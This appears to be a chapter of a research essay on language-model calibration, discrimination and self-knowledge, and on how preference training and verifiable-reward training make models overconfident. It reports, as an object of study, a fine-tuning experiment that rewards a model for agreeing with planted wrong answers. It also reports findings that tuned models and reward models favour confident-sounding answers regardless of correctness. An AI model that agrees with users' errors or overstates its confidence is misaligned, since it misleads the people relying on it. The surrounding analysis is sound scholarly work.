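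The game theorist Sergiu Hart provided the simplest proof in 1995, according to *Calibeating* (2022). *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a version of it, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Fix the number of days, and allow only forecasts in even steps, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Let the forecaster's loss be the calibration part of his Brier score, and let Nature gain whatever he loses. This is a game with a finite number of strategies.
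2. Suppose that Nature has to announce its plan first. The plan may involve chance, so the forecaster does not learn what the weather will be, but he can work out how likely rain is each day given the weather so far. He announces that probability, rounded to the nearest step. Over enough days, the frequency of rain comes close to each forecast he has used often, and his loss is very small.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. In such games, neither player gains from seeing the other's plan first. So if the forecaster can keep his loss small in reply to every plan, he has a strategy that keeps it equally small without seeing the plan.
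4. Some randomised strategy therefore keeps the forecaster's expected loss very small whatever Nature does. With finer steps and more days, the loss can be as small as we like.

Step 2 relies on knowing Nature's plan, but the strategy in step 4 does not. The argument shows only that this strategy exists, but Foster and Vohra also gave an explicit method. They write that a forecaster with "no meteorological knowledge" would be indistinguishable, by the standard of calibration, from one who knew the true probabilities.

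Stricter tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. An examiner can check calibration separately on many selections of days, as Dawid's examiner did with the days after rain. Foster and Vohra report that Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed an ignorant forecaster can pass even if the examiner uses every selection rule that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni also proved more generally that if a test ends after a finite number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can nearly always pass it too.

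There are two ways around these results. An ignorant forecaster would need an impractical amount of computation to pass some tests. Comparing forecasters is also easier than certifying one alone, and Foster and Vohra recommend proper scoring rules for the comparison. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

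The theorem does not explain how a language model becomes calibrated. Its forecaster sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, but a model answering a set of test questions usually gets no feedback between them, so it can't be using the same method. It could more plausibly be using Model A's method, which only requires learning during training how often it tends to be right about a certain kind of question and then stating that figure. Calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question would be better evidence that a model is assessing its answers, because an average learned from other questions would be less likely to fit.

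### The discrimination gap

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that language models lack discrimination more than calibration. In the published results they review on factual questions, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. One study they cite, which measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning, obtained an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. In a third, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

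Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect. Because of the overlap, the scores still separated right from wrong answers imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining on the least confident answers, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers.

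With 1,000 questions, this model would start with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and end with about 360 right and 50 wrong. Those 50 wrong answers are 5% of all the questions, but roughly one in eight of the answers the model still gave. For only 5% of the answers it gave to be wrong, a model with the same two distributions would have to discard more than nine in ten of its right ones. Yona and colleagues estimate that, for their original target, the model would still lose about 28% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and would lose less than 5% only at 0.95 or more.

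They also make a bolder conjecture, that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts and may be unable to separate all their truths from their errors. They cite studies of probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true, and which often fail on new kinds of statement. They also plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models decline few questions and make many errors. Those that make fewer errors decline many more questions and give fewer right answers. But the models also differ in how much they know, so the plot cannot show how many right answers any one of them lost by declining.

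Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models do contain the information and that researchers need better probes to find it. They reply that this assumes a single internal representation of truth that covers even the rarest facts, which they doubt. But the objection doesn't need so strong an assumption. An AUROC measures how well one signal separates right answers from wrong ones, so a low value doesn't rule out a better signal in the same model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also several generations old. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a confidence signal can be well calibrated and still fail to separate many right answers from wrong ones.

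Researchers disagree about which measure to report. Yona and colleagues favor moving away from ECE and prefer the full curve of right answers lost against errors avoided to a single AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for a deployed model, because it ignores whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer that a model is "70% sure" of needs the model to be calibrated. But to judge whether models care about being right, we need to measure discrimination, which is how well they can tell their good answers from their bad ones.

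### Calibration as evidence of tracking

Of the four marks of concern for truth, calibration bears only on tracking, and it is weak evidence either way. Model A is perfectly calibrated but gives the same estimate for its right and wrong answers, so its estimate does not track correctness. Model C's estimate does track correctness, even though its figures are far too high. A model that loses its calibration in training may therefore still track correctness. To find out, researchers would have to check whether its AUROC also fell.

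A high AUROC can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of questions. If half a test is easy sums and half is obscure birthdays, a model can score well by being sure of every sum and unsure of every birthday, without assessing any individual answer. A better test uses questions of one kind and similar difficulty, for the same reason that Dawid's examiner looked only at the days after rain.

Neither measure captures use, persistence or inquiry. Both are calculated from a confidence score for each answer and whether that answer was correct, so the result is the same whether the model hedged, declined or looked anything up. A researcher who took B's confidence from its token probabilities could find an AUROC of 0.81 even if B had stated all 100 answers as plain fact.

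## Whether models can tell what they know

The argument that models are not indifferent to truth depends on their being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The founding study of this is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

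They started with multiple-choice questions, taking the probability that a model gave to each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and both its accuracy and its calibration got much worse. It seems to be easier for a model to compare several options than to decide whether any one of them is right, which is what it has to do when it doubts its own answer.

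### Judging an answer already given

Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its own answer in three steps.

1. The model answers a question, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A new prompt repeats the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability that the model gives to (A) is its confidence, which the researchers call P(True).

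"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems, programming and story passage completion. Without examples in the prompt, the models gave most of their answers a P(True) close to 50%. With twenty worked examples, the largest model was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

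The model did better still on short questions when the prompt also listed five of its answers to the same question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. The list is a clue, because the answers disagree and Monroe is not the most common. This version of P(True) therefore draws partly on the agreement among repeated answers, which is itself a confidence signal.

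Models of every size were worse at sorting their own answers into right and wrong than at sorting answers from smaller models. Whatever leads a model to produce a wrong answer will probably also make that answer look right on review. Models also have no explicit way of telling that they wrote the answer in the prompt. P(True) is a judgment about whether a statement is true, which a model can make no matter who wrote the statement.

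### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". The model first answered each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The researchers then added a separate output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label with that output.

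On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. To see whether this ability would transfer, the researchers tested the same model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | Brier score, trivia training only | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, four-task training |
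|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked its chances on sums very well, but its Brier score was poor for so high an AUROC because its probabilities were badly off. Model C had the same fault, and relabelling could correct much of it. The model did worse on story completion. It gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 was well above the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Relabelling would have helped less here, because an AUROC of 0.606 is not far above chance. Neither version had trained on word problems, and both had their lowest or nearly lowest AUROC on them. Their Brier scores on word problems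 look respectable mainly because the model failed most of the problems and gave them low probabilities.

P(IK) did change sensibly with some information of a kind not seen in training. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On word problems, hints towards the right solution raised P(IK) more than hints towards a wrong answer, though the bad hints still partly misled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK). If the model had only learned an average success rate for each topic, P(IK) would not have changed in these ways.

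### Confidence in words

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. They used about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a percentage equal to its average accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledge that this method could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The training therefore taught GPT-3 how hard each type of problem was for it, rather than which of its individual answers were right.

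One test used questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the types of problem in the training data and 65% on these, so a model that repeated its training figures would have greatly underestimated its accuracy. GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a constant figure chosen from the training data and 0.37 for its token probabilities. But on multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored about the same as the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and the token probabilities scored best, at 0.104.

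Lin and colleagues checked whether simple clues to difficulty could explain these results. They built a formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. Stated confidence clearly beat the formula on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177), which supports their conclusion that such clues cannot fully explain what GPT-3 learned. On questions with several answers, however, the formula did nearly as well as stated confidence (0.297 against 0.290).

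In another version, GPT-3 learned to express its confidence with five labels instead of percentages. The names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 could evidently learn to sort its answers without relying on what people mean by "low confidence". The paper also points out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. Simple imitation is unlikely here because GPT-3 was much worse at arithmetic than people are, so a person's confidence in each answer would not have matched GPT-3's errors.

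Models' stated confidence is less reliable without special training. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues asked open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families for their confidence in answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. More capable models were no better calibrated, and their confidence was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Even the best of them did worse than the weakest model the researchers had trained on graded answers, and training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the methods that used no training. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that stated confidence is unreliable because models learn from human writing to express confidence as people do, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

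### Why fitting text can produce calibration

A model's answers can be calibrated even when its statements about how confident it is in them are not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) asked a model each question 50 times and measured its confidence in its most common answer as the share of attempts that gave it, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

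Nothing in a base model's training mentions confidence of this kind. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it could arise anyway.

1. Training penalises a model by −ln q, where q is the probability that it gave to the text that actually came next. This penalty is called the loss.
2. Suppose that on some questions the model gives 70% of its probability to its most common answer, in all its wordings, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer 6/7 as probable, and everything else 4/3 as probable. Its confidence would then be 60%.
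3. If training removes every improvement that is easy to learn, it will remove this one, and the model will end up calibrated.
4. The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to start adjusting at the first token. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying "Paris".
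5. Base models should therefore be calibrated on questions where they can predict the distribution of their own answers before they start to write.

In the example, the loss rises by ln(7/6) on the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right and falls by ln(4/3) on the rest. The average change is

0.6 × ln(7/6) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023.

The gain is small, but a model without it would be worse at predicting text, which is its only task.

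Nakkiran and colleagues prove two parts of this account. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment like the one in step 2 would lower its loss, and that it is nearly calibrated when such adjustments would barely lower its loss. For step 4, they show that if a model has a running estimate of how likely it is to finish with its most common answer, a small extra circuit on top of the model is enough to make the adjustment.

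Step 3 is an assumption. An earlier theorem about training supports a similar but weaker claim, but nobody has proved that training a language model removes every easy improvement. Step 4 also has a gap, because the proof shows that a small circuit could make the adjustment but not that training would find it. The whole account is therefore a conjecture, supported largely by experiments.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 calibration tests on open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Models trained further on rewards or preferences were often not well calibrated, which is consistent with the theory.

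Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. The theory allows for this too, since a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. Perhaps surprisingly, the models were too unsure. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their answers than calibration would require.

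In a further experiment, the researchers tested step 5 more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict each model's own final answer from the question alone. Where the add-on did this well, the model was usually well calibrated. This supports step 5, although the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

These results are also evidence of some discrimination. If a model's confidence varies from question to question and matches its accuracy at each level, its more confident answers must be right more often. The first premise therefore has good support for base models that give short answers to factual questions.

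The same account weakens the inference from calibration to concern for truth. It requires a model only to predict what it will say and to fit text that people have written, and neither task requires aiming at the truth. A base model may still have this aim, but we don't need to assume so to explain its calibration.

### When people write what is false

In this theory, the right answer to a question is the one that appears in text like the model's training text. That answer is nearly always true for capital cities and simple sums, but it may be false for popular superstitions. Suppose the answer is seven years of bad luck in 80% of the texts that cover what happens if you smash a mirror. A base model that fitted those texts perfectly would give that answer 80% of the time. It would be calibrated about what people write, but its most common answer would be false.

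*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, on topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest version of GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, did best among the models. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Because "no comment" counted as truthful, the paper also reports the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, which was 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the participant.

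Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked about the mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest repeated the superstition. We would expect this if larger models were better at imitating what people write. But the researchers had discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some of the rest may have exposed other weaknesses. To check, they wrote questions in the same form that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on these, which makes imitation the more likely explanation.

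Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory does not cover TruthfulQA, and that they would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on it. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that their largest model was well calibrated on the TruthfulQA questions when it chose among lettered options, and that larger models did not do worse in this format. A model may therefore contain information that counts against a popular falsehood and still repeat the falsehood when it writes freely. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two papers differ in the models they cover as well as the format. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the truth from what people say, and people have written down the correct answers to these questions too.

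The 2021 scores do not show how today's chatbots perform, because developers train these chatbots further after teaching them to predict text. Where preference training has reduced common misconceptions, that improvement does not bring text prediction any closer to aiming at the truth.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could pass many of these tests without any information about itself, by recognising questions that are hard for nearly every model and lowering its confidence on them. Similarly, a teacher can predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without knowing the individual students.

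Kadavath and colleagues tried to determine whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or only the question's general difficulty. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 40.9% and 47.7% respectively. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models' averages would have been higher on the same set of questions. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, so P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, though a difference of about six percentage points is small.

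Models A and B were also each trained to predict the other's successes. They were equally good at predicting which questions A could answer, with an AUROC of 0.863. B was better than A at predicting which questions B could answer, at 0.872 against 0.846. If self-knowledge explained B's advantage, A should also have been better than B at predicting its own successes.

Later studies mostly found that models have no advantage in judging their own answers. Kapoor and colleagues, who dispute the link between confidence and self-knowledge, found that capable models can learn to estimate how reliable another model's answers are without access to its internal workings. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted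 correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material.

The figures of 77.6% and 78.2% are less informative than they look, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly and always predicting success would do about as well. Xiao and colleagues got a stronger result with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on the past successes and failures of eight models together, and it predicted each model's correctness better than versions trained on that model's results alone, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Evidently, much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong is common to many models and can be learned from their past results. These predictors transferred less well to new sets of questions than to new models.

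Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide self-knowledge. They trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict, from a model's internal numbers as it read a question, whether it would answer correctly. Probes that used another model's internal numbers mostly did just as well. But on factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a sign that one model knows the answer is usually a sign that the other does too, and a probe on one can use that sign to predict whether the other will be right.

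When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the probes on a model's own internal numbers did better on all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small. In a version of the test that added a larger model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the original three models. There was no advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on the problem itself, while success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has stored. For example, nothing in a question about someone's birthday shows whether a model has learned the date.

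Choosing only the questions on which models differ may exaggerate the advantage, because on those questions any sign that the other model knows the answer misleads the outside probe. But this could happen only if a model's internal numbers contain signs of what that model knows, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on whether it exists.

Studies of a model's activations while it answers raise the same question. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that activations predict correctness from the first token of the answer. It also found that how strongly certain layers change the activations was a good predictor on trivia, which it attributes to how familiar the question is from training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers in which the model had written 48 tokens but not yet stated a result. A probe on the activations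 predicted whether the result would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. Across different questions, however, the probe did no better than a language model trained to make the prediction from the same text.

That paper also compared two answers to the same question, and the internal numbers still held some information about correctness. This is a better test of whether a model can assess its own answer, because the question is equally hard for both answers. The sample was small, with only 45 wrong answers in the main test.

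Research on other kinds of self-knowledge gives little reason to expect more. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's answers about sentences predicted its own token probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' predictions about their own behaviour are also largely not specific to the model making them. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions (0.24). Averaging removes some noise, which favours the other models, but direct self-reports also added almost nothing to predictions based on how models behave in general. However, Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted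 their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though mostly in simple settings.

The first premise does not depend on privileged access of this sort. A doctor who hesitates over a diagnosis because her colleagues often get it wrong has good reason for doubt, even without special insight into her own mind. Similarly, a model needs only a sense of a question's difficulty for its confidence to follow correctness to some extent. But it can't use that sense to detect that it lacks a fact most other models have learned. That would require the kind of signal that Ashuach and colleagues found, which was weak in their models. They and most of the other researchers studied open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, where the signal may be stronger or weaker.

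## What preference training does to calibration

Most researchers who measure calibration after preference training or training on verifiable rewards find that models have become overconfident. This finding is the main empirical objection to the claim that models care about being right.

### The early measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested their base models and an assistant they had trained from those models with RLHF. The assistant's calibration looked very poor, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 2.5, a split of 98% to 2% between two answers becomes 83% to 17%. The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning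 might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a similar loss of calibration after RLHF, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the more accurate a model was, the better its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it. However, they tested only the chat versions, so we can't tell from their results how much of that information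 each model lost.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and that fine-tuned model after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model towards the preferred answer in each pair. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits their theory that calibration comes from fitting text, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss used for text prediction, while DPO replaces it.

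Preference training does not always make models overconfident. When tuned models reasoned step by step, they were overconfident on harder mathematics problems but underconfident on school-level ones, as the base models had been.

### Before and after in recent models

Several studies from 2026 test the same model before and after a stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the token probabilities of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice exam questions. Developers had trained the tuned versions to follow requests, using methods that usually include preference training. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns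 from the model's, raised ECE by another 0.027.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five such pairs of models 22,267 factual questions with short answers. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models each produced between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061. In another of their experiments, the count for the tuned Qwen3-8B was 924 instead of 1,768, so the rough size of the increase is more reliable than any single figure.

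Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters and not to the chat template. But by their own counts, the template seems to account for most of the increase in two of the three models on which they tested this. For example, a Llama model made 18 confident errors before tuning, 637 after tuning with the template, and 108 after tuning without it, so removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase. Even without the template, confident errors were at least four times as common in the tuned models as in the base models, so tuning also has an effect of its own.

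The template also marks who wrote an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question with one of the four options given as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how confident it was in that answer. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. The researchers tested all four options for each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn, and the placement was enough to raise its confidence in them.

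Training on verifiable rewards can also increase overconfidence, even though it rewards right answers instead of approval. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five test sets rose from 49% to 60%. On one of the five, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. The ECE fell, but this can happen simply because a more accurate model gets more of its confident answers right. A separate measure, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

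The training also slightly weakened discrimination. AUROC fell on four of the five test sets, and the average of the five results went from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper's own summary gives the first figure as 0.796, which does not match the five results.)

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage calibration directly by training Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, and a bonus for confident wording. Despite the title, the change in calibration was tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.38). This is weak evidence that calibration withstands such rewards, because 750 training steps may have been too few to overcome the model's earlier training, which Sahoo suggests counteracted the reward.

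| Study | Stage of training tested | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Instruction tuning, six models | 49–81%, then 58–83% | 0.04–0.10, then 0.11–0.42 |
| Huang and colleagues | Instruction tuning, five models | 46–58%, then 38–48% | 0.02–0.10, then 0.26–0.40 |
| Ma and colleagues | Verifiable rewards, one model | 49%, then 60% | 0.31, then 0.25 |
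| Sahoo | Reward for agreeing with errors, one model | 56%, then 55% | 0.097, then 0.103 |

### How well calibrated are untuned models?

The first two rows of the table show base models with low calibration error, but Ma and colleagues write that every base model they tested was badly calibrated, with an error above 0.3 on competition mathematics. Much of this conflict comes from the word "base", which they use for a model before their own training. Their main example is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the Qwen3 models had already been through reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues therefore measured what further reinforcement learning does to a model that was probably already overconfident.

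The same caution applies to Sahoo's study. Sahoo describes his starting point as raw pretrained weights, but the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and he refers to its "instruction-tuned resistance".

The task matters too, since even true base models were miscalibrated, though too unsure, when they reasoned step by step about mathematics.

The remaining disagreement depends on which confidence signal researchers use. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.52, much higher than for the same models' token probabilities. Tuned models' stated percentages had even higher error, between 0.41 and 0.71.

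Some base models are also well calibrated despite having almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one test, researchers asked models for the probability that each of four options was true. Since one option in four is right, a model that assigned 25% to every option would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.1875. The smaller Gemma 3 base model had a calibration error of only 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188. Like Model A, it was calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so tuning had very little of that ability to remove on this test. The larger Llama 3.1 base model had nearly the same calibration error but a Brier score of 0.099, which shows that its estimates did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

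### Why rewards inflate confidence

RLHF usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. We can derive the best p(y) in three steps.

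1. Define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each original one by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever total Z makes them add up to 1: p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
2. Solve this for r(y) and substitute the result into the expression above, which becomes β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p*(y)).
3. The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The best that training can do is therefore to reach p*.

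Suppose that the original model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and that it is calibrated, so on questions like this the first answer is right 60% of the time. If the first answer earns 1 more in reward and β is 0.5, its probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, relative to the other's. It becomes

0.6 × 7.39 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) ≈ 0.92.

The model is now 92% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time, because training taught it that raters prefer the first answer but nothing new about the question.

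Whether this counts as overconfidence depends on why the raters prefer the first answer. Higher confidence may be justified if they can tell which answer is right, because the reward then carries information about correctness, but not if they prefer the first answer because it is better written or sounds surer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. Such a reward would inflate both a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities.

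The formula also shows when changing the temperature can repair the damage. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers the model already found likely, so the reward is c × ln p₀(y) for some constant c. Multiplying p₀(y) by exp(r(y)/β) then gives p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + c/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature to 1 + c/β would undo it. We would expect the repair that Kadavath and colleagues achieved at a temperature of 2.5 if their rewards worked roughly like this.

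Other rewards distort probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't correct. If the likelier answer always earns 1 more than the alternative, 60% becomes 92% and 90% becomes 98.5%. A temperature of about 5.9 would return the first to 60% but lower the second to 67%. The two stay in the same order, though, so someone with a record of the model's answers could correct both. The order can change if the reward varies between questions for reasons unrelated to truth. If the likelier answer has an advantage of 1.5 on the first question and none on the second, the first probability rises from 60% to 97% while the second stays at 90%.

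Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on verifiable rewards with nothing to keep its probabilities spread out, the best policy is to put all the probability on a single correct response. Any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward, so this is only one of the best policies, but the reward gives the model no reason to avoid it. Certainty about a correct response is harmless on the training problems, but it becomes harmful if the model is equally certain of wrong answers to new problems.

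The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Sahoo set β at 0.1, and his rewards for agreeing and contradicting differed by 2, so by the formula the odds of agreeing should have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. His model can't have come close to that, which is another reason to give his result little weight.

### Lost knowledge or a distorted scale

Suppose a tuned model is on average 98% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Training may have destroyed the information that separated doubtful answers from safe ones in the base model. Or that information may survive on a distorted scale, with doubtful answers at 95% and safe ones at 99.9%. The model has lost tracking, the first mark of concern for truth, only if the information is gone; if the scale is distorted, the model still has tracking, though its figures are misleading.

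Repairs help to distinguish these cases, and a repair is better evidence that information survived when it adds little information itself. A temperature is a single number, so it can't add information about which answers are wrong. Plaut and colleagues also needed only one number, a confidence cutoff below which the model abstained. They chose it using 20 questions with known answers, and it substantially improved the models' scores whether a wrong answer lost one point or two. The cutoff could help only if the models already tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

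However, reducing calibration error does not necessarily make a model's confidence a good guide to which answers are right. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured confidence after RLHF by how evenly a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Fitting a simple curve from this measure to accuracy cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. But the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The paper concludes that RLHF preserves the order of confidence while destroying its scale, but the AUROC was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance, so confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

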